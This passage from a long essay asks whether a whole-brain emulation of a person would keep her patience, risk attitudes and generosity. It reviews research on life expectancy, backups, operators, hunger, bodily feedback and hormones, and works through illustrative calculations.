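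But the association is too large for the survival formula to explain. *Longevity and Patience* (Falk, Hermle and Sunde, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported that ten more years of life expectancy was associated with valuing each 100 euros due in a year about 5 euros more today. Most adults have well below a 1% chance of dying within a year, so removing that risk would add less than 1 euro. Most of the difference must have another cause. People who expect long lives may develop different habits or plan further ahead, or some unmeasured advantage may make them both healthier and more patient. The 2019 version presented the result as an effect of longevity on patience, but the 2026 version claims only an association, because the study didn't follow the same people while their life expectancy changed.

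Sunde and colleagues found no significant link between life expectancy and risk-taking, altruism or trust. If Mara's emulation became more patient and less generous, its longer life expectancy might explain the added patience, but this study gives no reason to think it would explain the loss of generosity.

Chao and colleagues interviewed 175 people, with an average age of 47, in townships around Durban, South Africa, when AIDS had made early death common. The participants answered nine questions such as whether they would prefer 54 rand today or 80 rand in 30 days. They also estimated their chance of being alive in a year, and thirty-six put it at 60% or less.

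As expected from the formula, these 36 discounted steeply, with a median rate of 4.3% a day, compared with 0.8% among people who gave themselves a 70% to 90% chance of surviving the year. But the 67 people who were completely sure of surviving also had a median of 4.3%. The pattern was still U-shaped after adjusting for health, education and other differences, with the lowest discounting at a survival chance of around 80%. Age made no significant difference. Chao and colleagues call the high rates among the most confident "somewhat perplexing" and leave the explanation to future research.

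The size of these rates also suggests that the risk of death does not fully explain them. Someone with a 60% chance of surviving the year has about a 0.14% risk of dying each day, far below the 4.3%. The choices were hypothetical, and many participants may have needed cash. Still, people who felt entirely safe were not especially patient, so an accurate emulation that believed itself safe might not be either.

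### How people respond to news about survival

These comparisons are between different people, whereas an emulation is one person who learns that their life expectancy has changed. Experiments that give people information about survival are closer to this case, and they suggest that the information often does not change people's expectations of their own survival.

Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026), in *Longevity Beliefs and Retirement Planning*, surveyed 1,000 adults aged 25 to 60 in northern Italy. Interviewers told a random half the official life expectancy for someone of their age, sex and county. Before hearing it, people had underestimated this figure by 2.4 years on average. Those who heard it expected to live only 0.31 years longer than the others did, a difference that chance could easily explain, and their planned retirement age barely changed. Even people whose estimates had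 been eight years too low on average did not revise their own expected age at death.

They seem to have thought the figure applied only to others. Of the participants, 21% thought that people like them would die before 80, but only 1% expected to do so themselves. The correlation between the two beliefs was 0.09. When Curi and colleagues asked 262 academic experts to forecast the results, the experts assumed a correlation of 0.63 and predicted that the information would lead people to expect to live about two years longer. Testers who are sure how Mara would have taken the news about backups could easily make the same mistake.

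*Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, longer experiment in Malawi with adults aged 45 and over. Participants put their chance of living another five years at about 50%, compared with around 85% in life tables. The treated group watched three videos explaining that people in Malawi now live longer, and saw statistics for their own age and sex. A year later they rated a healthy stranger's chance of surviving five years 6.1% higher than they otherwise would have, but their beliefs about their own survival had not changed, either then or two weeks after the videos.

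Their behaviour still changed. An estimated 6.4% had several partners and did not use condoms, compared with 7.6% of the control group, and more of them abstained from sex. Ciancio and colleagues had thought that people who expected longer lives might take better care of their health. The participants' answers suggested instead that they had realised people with HIV were also living longer, which made a new partner more likely to carry the virus. If the researchers had not asked about several kinds of belief, they might well have attributed the change to longer expected lives. Similarly, learning that it has backups could change an emulation's choices through a belief that nobody thought to ask about, such as how long its friends will last or whether prices will rise.

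Neither experiment measured discount rates, and both gave people statistics about a group, whereas an emulation would learn something about itself. The closest human case may be Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disease of the brain. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital, and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who had started with the same risk and then learned, from a genetic test or early symptoms, whether they carried the mutation. Those who learned they carried it completed less college and job training. Someone with unchanged values would make that choice, since a shorter career leaves less time to benefit from training.

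Personal news of this kind seems to affect long-term plans. But Huntington's disease also damages the brain, sometimes before doctors diagnose it, and early damage could make study harder or planning worse. The change may therefore come partly from the illness and partly from the news. An emulation's changed choices present the same problem, since they may come from its new circumstances or from copying errors.

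Being reminded of death is different from learning that it has become more or less likely. In *Thinking about death reduces delay discounting*, Kelley and Schmeichel (2015) reported that people who had just written about their own death were more willing to wait for money than people who had written about dental pain. If the effect were real, an emulation that had just learned of its original's death might become more patient for a reason unrelated to its own life expectancy.

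Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, could not reproduce the original effect. They registered their plan in advance, used the same writing task and questions, and analysed 189 people, more than they needed to detect an effect as large as the original. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.088) and was in the opposite direction. They also found no effect on a standard 27-question test of discounting. A smaller effect remains possible, but there is now little reason to attribute an emulation's changed discount rate to thoughts of death alone.

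In the same paper, Tunney and Raybould did reproduce a different finding. Participants who pictured a personally relevant future event before each choice, such as a holiday or a traffic accident, were more willing to wait than those who pictured using a pencil. Pleasant and unpleasant events both had this effect. An emulation that has just learned it may live for centuries will probably imagine them, and could be more patient for a while as a result. Testers could check for this by repeating the questions after the novelty has worn off.

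### Connection to one's future self

Expecting to change is another reason to discount the future, and the survival formula counts it as part of pure time preference. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a person's present and future selves are linked by shared memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, and that these links usually weaken over time. On his view, it can be rational to care less about a distant future self, much as people are not required to care about strangers as much as about themselves. Part of Mara's 3% may reflect how much she expects to change.

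Bartels and Rips tested whether people discount in this way. In their first study, 39 students rated how similar they expected to be to themselves in 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and stated which sums at those times they would value equally. Students discounted more steeply over the periods in which they expected to change more, with a median correlation of −0.65 between expected change and patience. But students who felt more connected to their future selves were not generally more patient, and an earlier study by Frederick had also found almost no such relation. Expected change and discounting are both concentrated in the near future, so the correlation could come from anything else that follows the same pattern.

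Later studies in the series separated the effect of personal change from the effect of time passing. Students read about invented characters who went through a major upheaval, such as a religious conversion or a return from captivity, in 10, 20 or 30 years. They then chose between earlier and later payments for each character. They were less patient over periods containing an upheaval, averaging 2.86 on a patience scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.18 over other periods. The gap narrowed when Bartels and Rips chose events that should not affect the character's desire for money or chance of being paid, with averages of 2.96 and 3.11. The effect seems real but modest, and the evidence comes from students choosing for fictional people.

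The important factor for an emulation is how much it expects to change from now on. If it looks forward to upgrades, new bodies and centuries of experience, it may feel little connection to whoever collects a payment in 200 years, even if someone will almost certainly be there to collect it. A longer life expectancy could therefore make it more patient over ten years but have very little effect on its patience over 200 years. Running fast would weaken the connection further, since the emulation would change more in each calendar year.

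This makes the split between 3 points of pure time preference and 2 of hazard less secure than it looked. The 3 points could rise or fall because the emulation expects to change more or less than Mara did, even if the copy is undamaged and its basic values are the same. Testers could roughly estimate the size of this effect by asking Mara before the scan how similar she expects to be to her current self in ten years, then asking the emulation the same question afterwards.

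The upcoming scan could also distort the baseline. If Mara takes the tests a week before her scan and doubts that the emulation will be her, she might heavily discount a payment due in a year because she sees it as going to somebody else. The emulation, which faces no such change, would then look more patient than Mara. Testers should therefore measure her discounting well before she decides to be scanned.

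### Whether the fear of death would survive uploading

The emulation in the table with a discount rate of 3.1% has accepted that it is very unlikely to die. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, doubt that uploading would bring such peace of mind. They accept that good engineering could make the loss of an emulation extremely rare. If the hardware failed, another computer could take over, and if the running copy were lost, an operator could restart it from a backup. The emulation would lose only the memories it had formed since the backup, so death would become a matter of degree.

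They give several reasons why the fear would persist. The risk can never be zero, and anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter the data. The emulation would depend on hardware it might not control. A war, an economic crisis or a computer virus would remind it of this, just as terrorism frightens many people whom it is very unlikely to harm. People would also get used to each new level of safety and demand more. Finally, they argue that some of what we call fear of death is frustration with the limits of having a body, and an emulation would also face its own body's limits every day.

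Most of this reasonably supports the claim that fear of death wouldn't disappear completely, but it doesn't show that the fear would stay as strong as before. The evidence is also thin. The most direct example is a virtual-reality study whose participants became furious on learning that researchers would not, after all, preserve their digital likenesses for future generations. This suggests that people value a digital legacy, but it is little evidence of how much an emulation would fear death. The argument about bodily limits stretches the idea of death anxiety a long way, and annoyance at a clumsy robot arm isn't a reason to want money sooner.

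Linssen and Lemmens also quote the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who wrote that an accident becomes ten times more threatening if it takes away 900 years instead of 90. We can test this roughly with the formula, which gives a person facing a constant yearly hazard h another 1/h years of expected life. That is 50 years at a hazard of 2% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. Multiplying the yearly risk by the years at stake gives an expected loss of one year of life per year in both cases, so for someone who values all future years equally, Becker is right that greater safety brings no relief.

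With a pure time preference of 3%, Mara's remaining life is worth 1/(ρ + h) present years to her, which is 20 before the scan and about 32 after it. Her expected loss from the risk of death falls from 0.4 present years per year to about 0.03. If her fear were proportional to that loss, it should fall by more than nine-tenths. Real fear is probably not so closely proportional, and the Italian results suggest that people keep their expectations about their own deaths regardless of the statistics.

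Fear affects the emulation's discount rate only if it changes the emulation's estimate of the hazard. An emulation could dread deletion, still put the chance at 0.1% a year and discount at 3.1%. But if dread led it to estimate the chance at 2% a year, its discount rate would return to Mara's baseline of 5%. If Mara had always overestimated dangers that frightened her, the higher estimate would be a faithful response to the news.

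## Backups, dependence on an operator and risk-taking

Good backups would not necessarily make an emulation take more risks of every kind. *Does higher perceived risk of morbidity and mortality decrease risk-taking?* (Boon-Falleur, Dormont and Chevallier, 2022) separates hazardous behaviour, which can damage people's health or kill them, from willingness to accept uncertain payoffs, as in a gamble for money. Backups directly affect only hazardous behaviour. A harsh environment may even have opposite effects on the two, making hazardous behaviour more attractive while giving people reason to avoid uncertain payoffs.

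### Danger with and without a backup

Suppose that, before her scan, someone offers Mara 2,000 for a task with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her. She refuses because she values her life at 5 million, meaning she wants at least 5,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 5,000 to accept that risk.

Her emulation then gets the same offer for a task with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying its running copy. The operator backs it up every night, so the emulation would lose at most a day, which it values at 1,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, and it accepts. With monthly backups it could lose 30 days, but the expected loss would still be only about 30.

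The emulation accepts only if it regards the restored instance as itself. If the restored instance would be somebody else, a whole life is still at stake and the emulation should refuse, as Mara did. The backup also has to work. If the emulation puts the chance of a failed restoration at q, then

expected cost = [5,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q)] / 1,000

This is below 2,000 when q is below about 40%, so the emulation could distrust its operator a good deal and still take the job.

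The calculation changes if a task also endangers the backups. At a hazard of 0.1%, the emulation's remaining life is worth about 32 present years to it, compared with Mara's 20. If it values each of those years as much as she did, it values its life at about 8 million and would want 8,000 to accept the same 1 in 1,000 risk. An accurate emulation could therefore take more risks with its body than Mara did, but fewer with its data.

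### Why money gambles need not change

Neither having backups nor depending on an operator gives the emulation a reason to gamble differently with money. Mara took 400 for certain over an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. Neither option put her in danger, and a backup restores memories but not money lost on a bet.

Suppose the tester pays out in a year and Mara's chance of surviving until then is S. If money is worth nothing to her after her death, she compares

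S × u(w + 400) with S × [½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w)]

where w is the money she already has and u(w) is how much that amount is worth to her. S multiplies both sides, so raising it from 98% to 99.9% makes both options more valuable without changing which one she prefers. If her emulation starts taking gambles that she refused, its better chance of survival does not explain why.

### Changed wealth and needs

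Becoming software could change how much money an emulation has and what it needs money for. *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*, by Bacon, Conte and Moffatt, cites field and laboratory evidence that people accept more risk as they become richer. Mara's emulation would have to pay for computing instead of food and medicine. Linssen and Koene expect more detailed emulations to cost more to run, and worry that only the wealthy will be able to afford the best ones. Mara's savings may also have gone to her children.

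Suppose that having w is worth −1/w to Mara, so that each doubling of her money adds half as much value as the doubling before, and that she has 1,500 to draw on. The gamble leaves her with either 2,500 or 1,500. The average of −1/2,500 and −1/1,500 is −1/1,875, so the gamble is worth 375 to her and she prefers the 400. If her emulation has 4,000 to draw on, the same formula makes the gamble worth 444, so the emulation should take it even though the formula, which represents her values, has not changed.

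The 1,500 has to be the money Mara has in mind when she answers, not her total wealth. If she counted savings of 100,000, the gamble would be worth nearly 498 under the formula, and she would have no good reason to settle for 400. People who turn down small gambles are probably not thinking about their total wealth, so testers would need to find out which money the emulation was counting.

A debt could matter more than wealth. If the emulation owes 1,000 by Friday and the operator will otherwise pause it, a certain 400 does not help, while the gamble gives it an even chance of continuing to run. If it owes only 400, it should take the certain payment. Boon-Falleur and colleagues describe a similar argument, that people in difficulty take risks because the safe option may not be enough to reach their goal.

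### The operator as a background risk

A background risk is one that a person faces whatever they choose. In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) studied how an unfair background risk to wealth, such as one that loses money on average, affects people who dislike risk. They call people "risk vulnerable" if the background risk makes them more averse to any other independent risk. It also leads such people to put less money into risky investments.

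Risk vulnerability is a property of how someone values money, and some people may not have it. Gollier and Pratt show that people who become less averse to risk as they get richer have it if r″ ≥ r′r. Here r = −u″/u′ measures aversion to risk at a given level of wealth, and primes mark rates of change as wealth rises. Mara meets this condition because her formula gives r = 2/w, so r″ is 4/w³ and r′r is −4/w³.

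Now suppose there is an even chance that the operator will raise its fees and cost the emulation 1,000.

| Money the emulation can draw on | Value to it of an even chance of 1,000 or nothing |
|---|---|
| 1,500, as Mara had | 375 |
| 1,000, after a certain loss of 500 | 333 |
| Either 1,500 or 500, with equal chances | 269 |

The possible fee costs 500 on average. Being 500 poorer lowers the gamble's value to the emulation from 375 to 333, and uncertainty about the fee lowers it further to 269. The emulation would now take 300 for certain over the gamble, although Mara would have gambled.

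As well as raising its fees, an operator could pause the emulation or, as Linssen and Lemmens warn, erase or alter it. A fixed chance of deletion drops out of the comparison between gambles, just as S did. But a long pause could make the emulation lose its income, and an alteration could leave it less able to work, so both can act as background risks to its wealth.

If the operator deletes emulations that cannot pay, the risk of deletion depends on the gamble, and the outcome of a bet for 1,000 may determine whether the emulation survives. To predict the emulation's choices, testers would have to ask what it expects the operator to do and whether money could prevent it.

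### Fear of illness and gambling

Boon-Falleur and colleagues tested whether people who feel in danger gamble less. In June 2020, just after France's first COVID-19 lockdown, 3,353 adults estimated their chances of catching the virus, becoming very ill and dying. They also chose between various guaranteed amounts of money and an even chance of 300 euros or nothing.

Simply comparing worried and unworried people could mislead, because anxious people may both fear illness and dislike gambling. The researchers therefore used only the part of people's perceived risk that varied with the COVID-19 death rate in their area, which they assumed was unrelated to personality. People who felt in more danger took fewer monetary risks. The results for patience were inconclusive. As in Durban, people who felt moderately at risk were more patient than those who felt safest or most at risk.

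This method works only if local deaths affected gambling through people's fears for their own health, but they could also have made people worry about the local economy. The researchers suggest that participants may have expected medical bills or lost earnings, which would make this a case of background risk. Their measure also averaged the chances of infection, illness and death, so it cannot isolate the fear of dying. Sunde and colleagues, who looked at life expectancy alone, found no significant link with risk-taking. An emulation that felt sure of its survival but not of its income might therefore become more cautious with money.

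### Violence, disasters and economic shocks

Becoming an emulation would change many things at once, and studies of people who have lived through other upheavals disagree about whether they become more or less willing to take risks. In Kenya, violence after an election interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people. Jakiela and Ozier (2016), in *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences*, found that the share of participants showing extreme risk aversion rose by more than 80% immediately afterwards. They detected no harm to wages or job prospects, so lost income is an unlikely explanation. But in Burundi, Voors, Nillesen and colleagues found in *Violent conflict and behavior* that people exposed to violence were more willing to take risks.

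*Violence and Risk Preference*, a study in Afghanistan by Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues, found that people gave extra weight to certainty, especially if they had been exposed to violence and had just recalled a frightening experience. In a comment on the paper, Vieider (2018) argued that random answers could produce the same pattern. New experiments designed to separate the two explanations favoured random choice. An emulation that had merely become less consistent in its choices might likewise appear to have become more cautious.

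A similar split appeared after Japan's 2011 earthquake. In *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2015) followed 3,221 people from just before the earthquake. Men in places that shook harder became more tolerant of risk, and the change persisted five years later. Women showed no such pattern. The effect on men disappeared when the researchers used only answers collected after the earthquake, which is a good reason to measure the same person before and after.

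The effect was also small. A tenfold increase in the force of the shaking lowered men's risk aversion by about 5%. A change that small could easily go undetected in a single person, because a person's results vary from one test to the next.

Kiely and Sugastti (2026), in *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences*, found the reverse among 572 heads of rural households in Vietnam. Those who had more excess rain during a 2009 typhoon rated themselves less willing to take risks both one year and four years later. They also expected more storms at first, but that expectation faded while their caution remained. Pessimism about their future well-being accounted for much more of the effect than the expectation of storms did. That pessimism is also a belief, so the result does not show that their basic values had changed.

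Kiely and Sugastti repeat an observation by Liebenehm and colleagues that, with one exception, disasters have made people in rich countries bolder and people in poor countries more cautious. The effects do not always last. Thamarapani and Rockmore (2021), in *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences*, found clear differences between men and women a year after earthquakes, but these had disappeared within eight years.

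Financial hardship has more consistent effects, and Kiely and Sugastti report that it has regularly made people less tolerant of risk. *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2024) reviews the best-known study, in which Malmendier and Nagel used American surveys from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through poor stock returns were less likely to own stocks but no less likely to own bonds. A general dislike of risk would presumably have affected both, which suggests that they had become pessimistic about stocks in particular. Giuliano and Spilimbergo caution that most surveys cannot separate changed beliefs from changed preferences.

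Someone who wanted to excuse a change in an emulation's gambling could cite the evidence from Kenya if the emulation had become more cautious, or the evidence from Japan if it had become bolder. Mara's own reactions to earlier upheavals, such as a bereavement or a financial loss, would be a better guide to what an accurate copy of her should do.

### Emulations that an operator can reset

Brunet suggests another way in which backups could change behaviour. If an operator can undo what happens to an agent, and the agent can act on that knowledge, it may not go on behaving like someone whose actions have permanent consequences. People who dealt with it for long enough would notice less caution and weaker commitment. Brunet once presented this as a theorem but now calls it a conjecture, which depends on four assumptions:

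- The agent has information about whether an operator can save, revert or copy it, and this information affects its behaviour.
- Events have lasting consequences for the agent's goals, resources or commitments, and these consequences shape how it changes.
- The people judging the agent deal with it over a long period and can probe for signs that it has something to lose, such as caution and respect for its past promises.
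- The agent cannot cheaply and reliably fake those signs unless the first two assumptions hold.

The conjecture makes no prediction about short encounters, and it implies that a backup the agent doesn't know about should make no difference. The conjecture is untested, but Brunet proposes an experiment that separately varies whether an agent believes an operator can reset it and whether the operator actually does. If the conjecture is right, the agent's caution should depend on its beliefs and the consequences it has experienced, not on the operator's hidden abilities.

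It also applies less to ordinary backups than it may seem to, because restoring one resets only the emulation. If Mara's emulation breaks a promise and the operator then restores last night's backup, the person it let down will still remember. Nor does the backup recover any money the emulation has lost. Gambling would be different in a simulated world that the operator could rewind along with the emulation. If the emulation could replay a losing bet once, its chance of winning 1,000 would rise from 50% to 75%. By Mara's formula, the gamble would then be worth about 643, so the emulation should choose it over the 400.

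Brunet treats a clone's loss of caution as a serious failure, because the clone would be developing as a different type of system. Under the counterfactual standard, though, the change would be faithful if Mara would also have grown careless once someone could undo her mistakes.

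## A changed body and changed bodily reward

Backups and operators affect an emulation's choices mainly by changing what it believes about its future. A new body could affect those choices more directly, by changing how the emulation feels as it chooses. Mara may have had an aching knee and an empty stomach when she answered the baseline questions, and her emulation may have no knee or stomach.

### How bodily signals reach a choice

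The body sends signals to the brain through nerves and the blood. The spinal cord carries pain and touch from the trunk and limbs, and the vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut. The blood carries hormones such as ghrelin, which comes mainly from the stomach and generally rises before a meal and falls after it. In animals, ghrelin acts on the hypothalamus, a brain region that controls hunger (Geysen, Brands and colleagues, 2026, *Human risk taking and metabolic state*). It does this both by entering the brain from the blood and by signaling through the vagus nerve, although the nerve's role in people is less clear. Hunger also affects the dopamine pathways that drive people to seek rewards.

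The simplest effect of such signals is to change what an option is worth, as when hunger makes a sandwich worth more. The signals can also serve as evidence. Mara's belief that she has a 2% chance of dying this year may rest partly on stiff joints and shortness of breath, so an emulation without those sensations might feel safer even before anyone told it about backups. In the layered model, the first effect is a change of circumstances and the second is a change of belief, and neither changes her basic values.

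Hunger might also make people impatient or selfish about things unrelated to food. This is harder to place in the model because hunger would then be changing how Mara chooses. It would also matter more to testers, since they ask about money rather than food.

### Hunger and patience

In *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, Skrynka and Vincent (2019) tested 50 people twice, once after a meal and once after a ten-hour fast. The participants made hypothetical choices between a smaller amount now and a larger amount later of chocolate bars, money or music downloads. The researchers summarised each person's answers by the value of k in the formula

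value now = amount / (1 + k × delay in days)

A reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k days, which is its half-life.

| Reward | Half-life after eating | Half-life after fasting |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate bars | 35 days | 3 days |
| Money | 90 days | 40 days |
| Music downloads | 40 days | 12 days |

At these half-lives, £20 due in 30 days is worth about £15 to someone who has eaten and £11.50 to someone who has not. The result for music suggests that hunger makes people more impatient in general, because music, unlike money, can't buy food. On a logarithmic scale, the effect for money and music was about a quarter as large as for food.

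Suppose Mara took her baseline tests before breakfast, and hunger had raised her pure time preference in the same proportion as it raised k for money. A meal would then lower her pure time preference from 3 points to about 1.3, and her discount rate from 5% to 3.3%. Trusting her backups would take the rate to 3.1%. A tester could easily mistake the effect of breakfast for an effect of the backups. These figures are only illustrative, because the participants had an average age of 22 and discounted far more steeply than Mara.

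A larger experiment found that hunger changed choices much less. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and had 70 people fast overnight before each of two sessions. Participants drank a protein shake before the tests at one session and stayed hungry at the other. They chose between tasty and healthy foods, between a smaller book voucher sooner and a larger one later, and between ways of dividing money with a charity. Some of the choices had real consequences. Hungry participants picked tasty food more often, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.049). Hunger had no significant effect on patience or generosity. March and colleagues also cite an earlier set of five studies in which hunger made people only slightly more selfish in games like the dictator game, and no more selfish in games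 where the outcome depends on both players.

Other results are mixed. de Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014) reported in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* that hungry people were better at appreciating large future rewards. Skrynka and Vincent find this hard to interpret because the hungry group discounted even food less steeply than the others did. That may be because the two conditions used different people. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022) found in their review, *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, that hungry monkeys became less willing to wait for a drug, while hungry pigeons were about as patient as fed ones. The only human study of food deprivation in the review was Skrynka and Vincent's.

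The effect is more believable for choices about food itself. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes an experiment in which people who had soup first were more willing to wait for a larger amount of apple juice. An emulation that never gets hungry should therefore be more patient than Mara about meals, if it still wants them. For choices about money, the experiment by March and colleagues gives little reason to expect a change, though it cannot exclude a small one. It deserves more weight than the earlier experiment because it was larger and used real payments.

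Tiredness and craving also seem to have little effect on patience. In the experiments that Downey and colleagues reviewed, sleep loss had small effects on discounting and sometimes made people more patient. Of 11 human experiments on nicotine withdrawal, only four concluded that it made smokers less patient, and the reviewers think any effect is probably small. If Mara smoked, her emulation's not needing cigarettes would be a weak explanation for a large fall in its discount rate.

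Hunger does not seem to change how people treat gambles with stated odds either. Geysen and colleagues offered 37 men a choice between a certain €20 and a chance of winning up to €80, once about two and a half hours after a meal and once about eight and a half hours after one. The men gambled about as often in both states, and their levels of one form of ghrelin did not reliably predict their choices. A night without sleep made no credible difference to the choices of another 40 men. *Gambling on an empty stomach* reported that a 14-hour fast made participants less willing to gamble when the rewards were high, but only if they had learned the risks by trial and error. Mara's testers state the odds, so the loss of hunger would be a poor explanation if her emulation began to accept more or fewer gambles.

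People take appetite-reducing drugs such as semaglutide for months or years, so the drugs seem a closer parallel to a body without hunger than skipping one meal, but they also act directly on the brain. If someone taking them became more patient or gambled less, the cause could be the drug's effect on the brain's reward system, which an emulation that had only lost its stomach would not share.

### Losing feedback from the body

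A simplified body could remove signals that help people make decisions, as well as hunger. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily reactions such as a racing heart feed back to the brain and steer people away from bad options, an idea known as the somatic marker hypothesis. If he is right, an emulation without a heartbeat or a gut might take worse risks even if its brain model were perfect.

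Researchers usually test the hypothesis with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two of the decks lead to heavy losses over time, and the player has to work out which ones. Most healthy people learn to avoid them, while people with damage to the middle of the frontal lobes tend to keep choosing them.

*Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage* (North and O'Carroll, 2001) reports that people with complete loss of spinal cord function at the sixth cervical vertebra, in the neck, chose cards and won money much as matched healthy people did. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (Heims and colleagues, 2004) describes six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that starts in middle age and in which the nerves that regulate heart rate, sweating and other automatic reactions degenerate. These patients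 did at least as well as healthy people on the card game and performed normally on tests of social understanding. They scored worse only on a test of attributing emotions.

Neither condition cuts the brain off from the body entirely. The spinal patients still received signals through the vagus nerve and hormones, which North and O'Carroll suggest may matter at least as much as the spinal cord. The patients with autonomic failure still had feeling in their skin and muscles. A simplified body could remove all of these signals at once, without giving the emulation the years that many patients have had to adapt.

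The hypothesis also includes a fallback that would help an emulation. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, once the brain has learned to associate a situation with a bodily reaction, it can often reproduce the effect without the body, through what Damasio calls the "as-if body loop". Heims and colleagues suggest that this loop may have protected their patients, because they lost their bodily reactions late in life. An accurate emulation of a 70-year-old would inherit that person's learned associations.

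The fallback makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since almost any patient who chooses normally could be using it. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the view that bodily responses play an important role in producing emotions, and questions whether decisions normally depend on those responses. Losing the bodily signals should not by itself make Mara's emulation reckless, whether her brain can stand in for them or never needed them.

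About a fifth of healthy adults do badly on the card game, though, so studies of small groups of patients could miss a modest effect. The game also tests learning from losses, while Mara's gamble tests her attitude to odds she already knows.

Removing an unpleasant signal may affect choices more than removing a neutral one. People with chronic pain tend to score worse on the card game or switch decks more often than healthy people. If arthritis pain distracted Mara during the baseline, a pain-free emulation might score better than she did, and a tester might mistake the improvement for a change in her attitude to risk.

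### Hormones and their replications

Many of the studies that could be used to blame an emulation's new choices on missing hormones have not held up. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes a well-known experiment in which Kosfeld and colleagues found that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin increased the amount people sent to a stranger in the trust game. If the effect were real, a body without oxytocin might make Mara's emulation less trusting.

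*Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that six studies had failed to reproduce the result by 2015. It also reports that the original experiment's senior author then joined others in a large preregistered replication, and that in 2020 they said they could no longer endorse the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) covers a different test, which measures how securely people close an envelope holding their confidential answers. An earlier study using this test had found one of the strongest effects of oxytocin on any behaviour. Two new attempts ruled out an effect of that size, but not a small one.

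A large experiment also failed to confirm that testosterone changes economic preferences. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men either a placebo or a dose that raises testosterone in the blood by 60% to 80%. Half an hour later, the men played dictator, trust and other games, chose between gambles, decided whether to compete and gave to charity. The researchers tested nine predictions and found no evidence for any of them. Earlier experiments that had reported significant effects used between 24 and 118 people.

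Any effect of testosterone on giving in the dictator game must be small. Men who received testosterone gave away 4 cents less out of $10, with a 95% confidence interval from 30 cents less to 22 cents more. Scaled to Mara's 100, the interval is −3 to +2.2. Retest variation of 5 would hide even the largest of these effects in a single comparison.

But we can infer little from a single dose about a body that never produces the hormone. Dreber and colleagues leave open whether long-term exposure affects choices, and they studied only men. A permanent lack could affect the brain too slowly for a half-hour experiment to detect. The evidence therefore counts against a missing hormone as the cause of a sudden change in Mara's emulation, but much less against it as the cause of a gradual one.

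### Living in an unfamiliar body

An emulation may also react to what its new body looks like or can do. People adopt substitute bodies easily. Linssen and Lemmens describe how someone who steers a robot and sees through its camera soon feels present where the robot is. When an experimenter threatens the robot, for instance by holding it over a cliff, the operator's skin reacts as it would to a threat to their own body.

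Mara's emulation might know that a dangerous job puts only a replaceable robot at risk, but still feel as frightened as Mara would have been, and refuse. If Mara usually let such fears decide for her, the refusal would be faithful to her.

An emulation's appearance may also affect its choices. Linssen and Lemmens cite virtual-reality experiments by Yee and Bailenson (2007), in which people inferred from their avatar's looks what sort of person they were expected to be, then changed their attitudes and behaviour to match. An emulation with a young athlete's body might take more gambles because it thinks young athletes do, and one with a tall, imposing body might bargain harder.

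This could happen even if no signal from inside the body changed. The direction of the change would depend on Mara's own ideas about athletes or tall people, which testers could ask her about before the scan. However, a short session with an avatar is limited evidence about a body that someone lives in. The body's influence might grow over the years or fade once it became familiar.

An emulation would also need practice to use a very different body. Linssen and Lemmens mention virtual snakes and crows, whose ways of moving rely on nerve circuits that humans lack. An emulation that is still learning to fly may be tired of failing and have little attention for a tester's questions about money.

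### Three possible bodies

Engineers could simulate the original body in detail, with its hormones, digestion and aches. They could build a simplified body that sees, hears and moves but has no hunger, pain or fatigue. Or they could give the emulation new abilities and let someone adjust how much pleasure it gets from eating, touch and rest.

Adjustable pleasure could make money less useful to an emulation. Mara spends some of her money on good dinners and a comfortable bed, which her emulation could enjoy for free. If this makes any money the emulation keeps half as valuable to it, its answers to questions about discounting and gambles need not change, because every sum on offer loses the same proportion of its value.

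The dictator game is different, since the stranger still has to pay for dinner. Suppose Mara's gift of g out of 100 is the one that maximises

0.7 × ln(100 − g) + 0.3 × ln(g)

where the first term is the value to her of what she keeps and the second is the value she places on what the stranger gets. The best gift is 30. Halving the first weight to 0.35 raises it to 100 × 0.3/(0.35 + 0.3), or about 46. The emulation would give away half as much again while caring about the stranger exactly as Mara did.

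Adjustable pleasure could still change discounting if the adjustments affected the present and the future unequally. A setting that made waiting less tedious would lower the discount rate, and one that made immediate pleasures more intense would raise it.

| Body | Discounting | Gambles with stated odds | Giving and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation of the original | Little change from the body itself | Little change | Little change |
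| Simplified, without hunger, pain or fatigue | More patience about food; probably little change for money, with a lower rate possible if Mara was hungry at baseline | Probably little change | Probably little change; slightly more giving possible if Mara was hungry at baseline |
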